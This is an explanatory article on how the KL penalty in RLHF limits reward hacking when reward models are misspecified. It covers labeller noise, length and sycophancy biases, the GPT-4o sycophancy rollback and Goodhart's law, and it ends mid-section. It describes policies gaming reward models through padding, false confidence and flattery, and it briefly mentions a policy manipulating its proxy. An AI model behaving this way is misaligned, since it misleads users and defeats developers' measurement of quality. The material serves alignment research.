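# How the KL penalty limits reward hacking in RLHF when the reward model is misspecified

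## How RLHF trains a language model, and where the KL penalty enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when a goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful reply, but most readers can pick the better of two. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score text, and then train the language model to write text that scores highly. The scores reflect what people want imperfectly, so a language model trained hard enough on them drifts towards text that scores well but that people dislike. Most RLHF systems therefore add a KL penalty, which lowers the language model's reward as it moves away from its starting point. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has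 moved.

### From a base model to reinforcement learning

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, a model built to follow instructions, as its standard. Later recipes have more stages but elaborate on the same parts.

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. It continues text instead of answering questions. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the name George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same next-token training on prompts paired with good responses, on the order of 10,000 of them in the InstructGPT recipe. The resulting model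 answers the question and then stops.

Next they collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to one prompt, and a person picks the best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labellers four responses at a time in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper that set much of the pattern. Picking the best response avoids two problems they met when they first tried asking for scores from 1 to 10. Two good labellers would use the scale differently, and scores drifted over the course of training as the text the labellers saw changed.

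The reward model is then trained on these comparisons. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score for each pair of prompt and response. Training adjusts the network so that the responses people chose score higher than the ones they rejected. This is most often done with the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response.

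The next step is reinforcement learning, where the language model is called the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it as a whole rather than word by word, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues repeated this process for two million responses, using reward models trained on at most 60,000 human labels. Almost every score used to train the policy is therefore the reward model's estimate of how a person would judge a response that no person has read.

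### The objective

If the score were all that mattered, training would simply seek the policy with the highest average score. RLHF seeks something else:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a response sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and responses. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model that reinforcement learning started from. The *penalty coefficient* $\beta$ sets how much the policy's distance from the reference counts against its score. At $\beta=0$ only the score counts, and a very large $\beta$ keeps the policy very close to the reference.

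The KL divergence for a given prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

and the objective averages it over prompts. To estimate it, let the policy write a response, compute how many times more probable that response is under the policy than under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over many responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

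A case with two possible responses, A and B, is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the reference gives each a probability of one half, and training moves the policy to 90% A and 10% B. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368\text{ nats.}$$

The second term is negative because B has become less probable. The penalty on a single response can therefore be slightly negative, which adds to the reward, although the average penalty is never below zero. Swapping the two distributions changes the KL divergence to 0.51 nats, so it is not a distance in the strict sense, though practitioners often call it one.

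Because the KL divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, it stays fairly small when the policy narrows its choice among ordinary responses, but grows large when the policy often gives very unusual ones. Dropping B altogether gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Always writing something the reference writes one time in a million gives $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, about 13.8 nats.

If A scores 1 and B scores 0, moving from 50/50 to 90/10 raises the average score by 0.4. At $\beta=1$ the penalty is 0.368, so the net gain is 0.032. Moving from 50/50 to always producing A would add 0.5 to the average score but incur a penalty of 0.693, a net loss. The best policy at this $\beta$ produces A about 73% of the time. In general, the best policy multiplies the reference's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to one. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalties are a tenth as large,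 and always producing A is better than stopping at 90/10. So even when the score is perfectly accurate, the policy that maximises the penalised objective does not achieve the highest possible average score.

A response has many tokens, and the KL divergence adds up across them. In one task, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue a passage from a novel in a happier tone, and adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for continuations of at most 24 tokens. Shifting 24 successive choices from 50/50 to 90/10 would give a divergence of about 8.8 nats, so 10 nats is a moderate shift at each token. It is a large shift over the whole continuation, because a log ratio of 10 means that a response is about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference.

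In the training loop, the penalty usually enters as a deduction from each response's score. The algorithm maximises

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

whose average is the objective above. The size of $\beta$ means little without the scale of $r$. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's own responses, so the value of 0.1 that they used for summarising news articles charged a tenth of a standard deviation of reward per nat.

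### A fixed anchor and a moving one

That loop often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO has its own restraint, which is easy to mistake for the KL penalty because both discourage change in the policy.

In each round of PPO, the policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm records the probability the policy gave each token. It then takes a few gradient steps on that batch. After each step, it computes the ratio of each token's new probability to the recorded one. PPO's clipping sets a token's gradient to zero once this ratio has moved past a set margin, typically 20%, in the desired direction. The next batch starts from the updated policy and records new probabilities, so the point of comparison changes during training.

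Clipping therefore limits the size of each update but not the total change over many updates. Suppose that every batch raises a token's probability by the full 20%, which stays within the clipping range. After fifty batches, the probability has grown about 9,100-fold, enough to go from one in ten thousand to nine in ten. The KL penalty compares the policy with the model that training started from, so each appearance of this token then adds about 9 nats to the response's log ratio.

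Lambert gives another reason to distinguish clipping from the KL penalty. Many runs on language models take only one gradient step per batch. The new and recorded probabilities are then still identical when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping has no effect and only the KL penalty restrains the model. However, Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one for its 405-billion-parameter model.

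### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than RLHF on language models. Control theorists had studied problems in which an agent maximises reward while deviating as little as possible from a prior policy, under the name of KL control. Natasha Jaques and colleagues brought this to neural sequence models in *Sequence Tutor* (2016). They first trained a model to imitate data, treated it as the prior, and then trained a new policy to maximise

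$$\mathbb{E}[r]/c-\mathrm{KL}.$$

Multiplying by the constant $c$ gives the RLHF objective, with $c$ replacing $\beta$. Their rewards came from rules of music theory, not human judgments. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) introduced human reactions in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained dialogue systems on a fixed batch of recorded conversations with people, then deployed the systems live.

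Ziegler and colleagues credit both papers for the constraint. They combined it with the other parts of the modern pipeline, which are a pretrained language model (GPT-2, with 774 million parameters), a reward model fitted to explicit human choices, and PPO. On their style tasks, 5,000 comparisons were enough for labellers to prefer the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. They expected the penalty to reward variety in the policy's responses and to keep the policy from moving too far outside the range where the reward model is valid. The penalty also helped define the style tasks, since the labellers judged style and the penalty was meant to encourage coherent, on-topic text.

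Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty in 2020 to train summarisation models, and InstructGPT later applied it to following general instructions. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from small changes in data collection. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty against a reference policy as a regulariser. The main exception is training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where many developers have removed the penalty.

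### Proxy reward and true reward

That exception suggests that the penalty is there to limit the effect of errors in the reward. A program that checks a sum is rarely wrong, but a reward model only estimates human preferences. Describing its errors requires a few terms.

The *proxy reward* is the score that training optimises, here the reward model's output. The *true reward* is how good a response is by the standard that the reward model was meant to capture. The proxy is easy to compute for any text. Nobody can compute the true reward, and the nearest substitute is to ask careful people to judge a sample of responses. *Misspecification* is any difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. It may be systematic, as when a reward model scores long answers too highly, or random, as when chance errors in a small set of labels distort the scores.

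Training on a misspecified reward model still improves responses if score and quality mostly rise together. In *reward hacking*, the policy instead raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, without the intended improvement. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than plain ones, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score because of some accident in the reward model's training. Neither requires the policy to intend anything, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well.

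*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy can still score highly on new prompts, because the flaw is in the reward model. The reward curve keeps rising during the run, so developers can detect the decline only through another measurement, such as a new round of human comparisons.

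### The argument for the penalty

The case for the KL penalty as a defence against reward hacking has three steps.

1. The reward model is wrong somewhere. It has learned from a limited number of comparisons by particular people, and it must score far more text than they ever judged.
2. Optimisation finds where. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring responses whether the score is deserved or mistaken, so over millions of samples the mistakes that favour a response become targets.
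3. Closeness to the reference limits the harm. In the simplest setup, people compared responses that the reference policy wrote, so the reward model should be most reliable on text of that kind, and a policy that stays close goes on writing mostly such text.

The third step is the least secure. It assumes that the damaging errors lie in text the reference rarely produces. It also needs a $\beta$ small enough to allow real improvement but large enough to stop the policy before it reaches those errors. Developers have to choose that value without seeing the true reward.

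## Why a reward model learned from limited, biased comparisons is wrong

Reward models have large enough errors that the choice of $\beta$ matters, and collecting more comparisons would fix them only in part. More labels of the same kind reduce the error from random variation in people's choices. Other errors remain because labellers compare responses from only a few models, share certain biases, and want different things from one another, while the reward model gives each response a single score.

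### What comparisons can determine

Written out, the Bradley–Terry model's step from a difference in scores to a probability of preference is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, developers minimise the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

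$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})-r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\big)\Big]$$

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the canonical formulation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice, so minimising it is maximum-likelihood estimation. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes much harder to raise its score relative to the rejected response's.

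The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. This is harmless because the policy also chooses among responses to a given prompt, and the constant cancels there too. A more serious problem is that the loss constrains score differences only between responses like those that people compared. The score of any other kind of response depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

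### Noise in the labels

People choose somewhat at random, especially between similar responses. Suppose people in general prefer one response 73% of the time. With 100 labels, the observed share has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels about 0.44. A reward model pools information across prompts, but this part of its error still shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels.

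Agreement between labellers gives a rough idea of how noisy the comparisons are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) found that labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers judging two samples from a single RL policy, to about 85%, for the most proficient labellers and the easiest pairs. These figures exclude comparisons on which either judge was indifferent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Agreement was 77.3% in a separate group that had not gone through the screening test.

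Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them by agreement. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Agreement also depends on the task. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student annotators agreed on 70% of comparisons about helpfulness and 86% of those about harmlessness. Ziegler and colleagues used four-way choices and matched their labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summarisation, compared with 25% for guessing.

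Some of this disagreement averages out. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority vote of three labellers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Independent errors, which more labels would correct, would produce almost the same gain. If each comparison has a right answer and every judge, labeller or researcher, independently finds it 83% of the time, then two judges agree on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three agrees with a fourth judge on 78%. But the figures are weak evidence against shared errors, because a mistake that everyone makes counts as agreement.

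### Responses unlike those that people compared

Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs sampled from a single policy. Responses from one source tend to vary in only a few ways, and some of their properties change together, so the reward model cannot learn which property determined people's choices.

Suppose that each response has a quality $q$ and a length $l$, measured on comparable scales, and that $q=l$ for every response that labellers saw, because the better answers happened to be the fuller ones. The true reward is

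$$r^*=1.5q-0.5l,$$

so people dislike padding. The fitted reward is

$$r=0.5q+0.5l.$$

Whenever $q=l$, both formulas give the same number, so they predict the same probability for every comparison in the data and have the same loss. More comparisons of this kind would not distinguish them.

If the policy then writes a response with 10 more units of length and no more quality, the fitted reward rises by 5 and the true reward falls by 5. The reward model predicts that people will prefer the padded version 99.3% of the time, but they would prefer it only 0.7% of the time.

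Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the data equally well, but gradient descent on a linear model that starts from zero arrives at exactly 0.5 and 0.5. This happens because the two responses in each comparison differ by the same amount in quality as in length, so each update moves both weights equally. The fitted model therefore rewards length, even though the people who made the comparisons dislike it. Given two responses of equal quality, one of them 2 units longer, people would choose the longer one 27% of the time, while the fitted model predicts 73%. A few dozen such pairs would be enough to expose the error.

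Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give the general theory of such uncovered directions. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response, $r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$. In a language model, $\phi$ would be the output of the last layer before the score. Let $z_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$, and let

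$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i z_i^\top .$$

Write $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$ for the error in the maximum-likelihood weights. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ does not depend on $n$. The left side is the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences, taken over the comparisons in the data. It shrinks as $n$ grows, but it measures errors only along directions in which the compared responses differed. In the example of quality and length, every $z_i$ is a multiple of $(1,1)$ and the error is $\Delta=(-1,1)$. The left side is exactly zero although each weight is off by 1.

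### Why trusting the best fit can fail

An error in an uncovered direction does harm only when a policy acts on it. Zhu and colleagues construct a small example of this harm, with four possible responses and true weights $(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

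Labellers compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of $n$ comparisons, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the remaining one. A labeller following the Bradley–Terry model picks $a_2$ over $a_3$ about 27% of the time, even though $a_2$ is worse. When that happens, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight. The other comparisons cannot correct this, because $a_1$ and $a_2$ both have the first feature and it cancels from their difference. A policy that picks the highest fitted score then chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$ and gets at least 1 less true reward than $a_4$ gives. The expected loss is provably above 0.1 for every $n > 500$, so it does not fall towards zero as $n$ grows.

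The proposed alternative is a pessimistic policy, which keeps all the weights $\theta$ that are statistically compatible with the comparisons and scores each option by its worst case among them. In effect, this subtracts a penalty from the fitted score that grows with the option's uncertainty. The scores of $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on the first weight, which is estimated from a single comparison, so their worst-case scores are low. The score of $a_4$ depends only on the second weight, which is estimated precisely from $n-1$ comparisons. The pessimistic policy's loss therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

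Labellers never compared $a_4$ with another response, but the pessimistic policy can still choose it safely because $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ in the same way that $a_1$ differs from $a_2$. A reward model can thus be reliable on new responses, as long as they differ from one another in ways that labellers have already judged.

Zhu and colleagues' exact method does not carry over directly to a neural network, but they argue that keeping the policy close to the original model, as InstructGPT did with its KL penalty, is another way to introduce pessimism, and that their analysis gives a reason to do so. The two match only loosely, because pessimism lowers a response's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, while the KL penalty lowers the score when the response is improbable under the reference policy. They roughly agree if the reference policy wrote the responses that people compared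 and those responses varied enough. For rewards that are not linear in known features, the paper's error bound also contains a term that does not vanish with more data.

Recent benchmarks measure how often reward models fail on text from many sources. Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts, most of them unseen questions from real users, with responses from 20 models or from people. In most of the six categories, the reward model must score one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing gives 25%. The best reward model they tested averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers, but only 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter. The benchmark mostly measures correctness rather than agreement with human taste, and its responses are ordinary model output, not text that training has pushed towards a high score.

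Malik and colleagues also found that a high benchmark score does not guarantee good RLHF results. Performance after training could drop significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. This would be expected if a reward model is more reliable on text resembling its own family's, but the result does not establish the cause. In a related finding, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) showed in *One Bias After Another* that the scores of five reward models, four of them near the state of the art, correlated with how typical a response was of particular language models' writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues suspect that reward models pick up the styles that dominate public preference data.

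### Biases that labellers share

In the example of quality and length, the labellers' preferences were sound but the data were too narrow. Often the preferences themselves differ from the true reward. Suppose labellers pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives the longer response a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. More labels make this estimate more precise, but it converges to 0.41 even though the true difference is zero.

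Length is the best-known case. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in preference datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew like this. The bias is hard to remove because length also carries some real information about quality. The paper reviews two methods that weakened the link between length and reward, one by balancing lengths in the data and the other by giving length its own output in the reward model. Both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer answer.

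Correcting a reward model's bias toward long answers can also overshoot. Fein and colleagues took school mathematics problems and paired an incorrect solution with a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases. The older of the models they tested favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

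A confident tone has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues added a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores would earn more reward by sounding certain, whether or not it was right.

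Human comparisons can also reward flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed existing comparisons and found that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's own views. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models still have this bias, using only questions that each model could score correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured that answer in 24% to 63% of cases. An attempt to subtract this bias from the models' internal representations failed because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts that contained a misconception. Public reward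 models gave the agreeing responses the higher average score on a significant share of the prompts.

A label records which response won but not why, so a fitting procedure cannot separate the reasons people would endorse from the ones they would not. Replacing human labelers with a language model does not necessarily help. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's language model Gemma chose between responses, guided by the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave it a positive weight.

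The choice of labellers also affects the reward model. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors, and the wider public never checked most of their judgments. Held-out labellers tested whether the results carried over to other people, but they came from the same vendors. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Anthropic's annotators were largely crowdworkers from white ethnic backgrounds. Doubling the number of labels from the same pool would reproduce its preferences more exactly. Ziegler and colleagues also saw a danger in using one pool for both training and evaluation. A good result then shows that the policy satisfies those labellers, but not that their judgments capture what developers care about.

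### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a version of this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing an update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to a ChatGPT model trained with reinforcement learning on several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together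 they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The account does not mention a KL penalty, so it is evidence about biased feedback but not about how well any penalty worked.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and none of its deployment tests measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so users' preference for agreement could raise the trial results as well as the training reward. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

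A rating given straight after a reply also misses what happens later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may welcome encouragement and regret acting on it days later, but the data include only the first reaction.

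### One score for people who disagree

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference." A standard reward model has the same limitation, because it gives a response the same score no matter who reads it.

Suppose that 60% of people always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a detailed one. A Bradley–Terry model scores the short answer 0.41 higher, just as it would if every person chose the short answer 60% of the time. Developers can't distinguish these cases from the comparisons unless they record who made each one. A policy trained hard on this score gives everyone the short answer, even though 40% of people always prefer the detailed one.

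Other patterns of disagreement do not fit any set of scores. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. This can happen even when each person is consistent, and asking more people does not change it.

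Two studies suggest that the problem is large where tastes differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular user. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, did not exceed 76% accuracy in any domain. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models on human ratings of personalised responses. The models' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). Much larger language models acting as judges did about as well. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another on the same task, so part of the shortfall comes from asking for a single verdict when the true reward depends on who is asking.

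## How unconstrained optimisation finds the reward model's errors

A reward model with these faults can still be accurate on average, because its overestimates and underestimates may largely cancel over a random batch of the reference policy's responses. But overrated responses are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones, since a response reaches the top partly by being good and partly by being overrated. Keeping only the top scorers therefore selects for overestimates as well as quality, and reinforcement learning does the same.

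This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives four mechanisms behind the law, following a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant. Two of them explain most of what happens to reward models under optimisation. *Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the proxy and makes the score overstate the gain. *Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated, and it can turn the gain into a loss.

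### Noise makes true reward rise more slowly

Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, $r=r^*+z$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive how much true reward to expect from a response with proxy score $s$. If $r^*$ and $z$ are both normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid r=s]=\mu+(s-\mu-\mu_z)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(r^*)+\mathrm{Var}(z)},$$

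where $\mu$ and $\mu_z$ are the averages of the true reward and the noise. The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from true reward. If that share is 80%, a response that scores 10 points above average is on average 8 points better than average.

Now let both averages be 0 and both variances 1, so that the fraction is one half. This reward model would pick the better of two random responses 75% of the time, about as often as labellers agree with each other on summaries. If we draw 1,000 responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest proxy score, that score will be about 4.6 on average, because the proxy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ and the largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. On average, only half of the winner's score, about 2.3, is true reward, and the other half is noise. Choosing by true reward instead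 would give a response worth 3.24 on average.

| Responses drawn | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The gap between the two rewards keeps growing, but the true reward never falls, because each extra point of proxy reward adds half a point of true reward at any score. If this were the only kind of error, developers would overestimate their models but have no reason to stop optimising.

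That conclusion depends on how the noise is distributed. Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for noise confined to a narrow range, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when the noise has heavier power-law tails than the true reward, the two are negatively correlated among the top scores.

*Embedded Agency* describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest kind to beat, because Bayesian statistics supplies the correction, which is to shrink each score towards the average, as the formula does. This changes which response wins only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, if one response scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 and another scores 4 with a noise variance of 3, their expected true rewards are 1.5 and 1, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice. A standard reward model outputs only the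 score, so neither the developers nor the training algorithm can tell from it which response's score is noisier.

### Leaving the range of the comparisons makes it fall

Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for true reward, and in their experiments its score first rose and then fell. Well-behaved noise cannot produce a fall, and they expect that extremal Goodhart mainly caused it.

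A reward model learns that some feature goes with better responses. This relationship may hold across the responses that people compared but break down when the reward model extrapolates beyond them. Optimisation moves the policy in the direction that increases the feature, so if the relationship breaks down anywhere along that path, enough training will reach that point.

Suppose that a few examples improve an answer, while too many make it tedious. An answer with $t$ examples has true reward

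$$r^*=t-0.05t^2,$$

which peaks at ten examples. Labellers compare answers that contain none, one or two, and the reward model fits a straight line, $r=0.9t$.

| Examples in the answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 20 | 18 | 0 |
| 30 | 27 | −15 |

The line fits the labellers' comparisons almost perfectly. It predicts that 71% of people will prefer one example to none, and the real figure is 72%. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence would take roughly 8,000 labels on that one pair. Unlike in the example of quality and length, the reward model here rewards the right feature. It goes wrong only because the line keeps rising past ten examples, where the labellers made no comparisons.

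A held-out test set of similar comparisons would not reveal the problem either. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

The two remaining kinds in the taxonomy are causal and adversarial. In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality only because something else produces both. Gao and colleagues give the example of length, which correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so padding an answer raises its score without improving it. They expect this to look much like noise in their experiments, with true reward lagging behind the proxy. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. They judged in 2022 that their models were not capable enough to do this, and warned that their trends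 might not hold for models that were.

### Why reinforcement learning reaches further than sampling

Drawing many responses and keeping the best (best-of-$n$ sampling) leaves the reference policy itself unchanged. A response has to turn up among the $n$ draws before anyone can select it, so the method can make no response more than $n$ times as probable as it was. The resulting KL divergence from the reference is

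$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence is 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples. Gao and colleagues' largest experiment of this kind used 60,000 samples and reached only about 10 nats.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced. Suppose that eight stock phrases each add a little to the proxy reward, and that each appears independently in 1% of the reference policy's responses. All eight would appear together once in $10^{16}$ responses, whereas the best of a million samples would typically contain three or four.

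During RL, each phrase appears about 100 times in the first 10,000 responses, and the algorithm can reinforce each one separately. Once the policy uses each phrase half the time, one response in 256 contains all eight. When it uses each phrase 99% of the time, 92% of responses contain all eight, and the divergence from the reference is 36 nats. Getting the same result by sampling from the reference would take more than $10^{16}$ draws per prompt.

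This works only because each phrase raises the score on its own. If the reward model gave extra points only when all eight appeared together, the policy would almost never produce such a response, and training would have almost nothing to reinforce. RL is most likely to exploit errors that it can reach in small steps, each scoring higher than the last. Smooth biases, such as giving more points for every additional example or for a more urgent tone, can be exploited this way.

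Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of this divergence comes from changes that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward, so Gao and colleagues caution against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised. Stiennon and colleagues' results support this. When PPO and best-of-$n$ reached the same average proxy reward, labellers found the responses about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved further from the reference. The greater risk with RL is that it can continue to proxy rewards that sampling could never reach.

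### Summaries trained too hard

Ziegler and colleagues trained a small language model to write text that a sentiment classifier, standing in for human labels, would rate as positive. They found that letting the policy move further from its starting point earned more reward but produced less natural text, an early sign of the trade-off.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested the same thing against people's judgments. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of their reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL coefficient $\beta$ to change the strength of optimisation. The policy ended 3.8 nats from the supervised model at $\beta = 0.10$, 9.4 nats at 0.07 and 19 nats at 0.05, so halving the coefficient allowed five times the divergence. The most extreme policy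 whose output they published reached about 250 nats.

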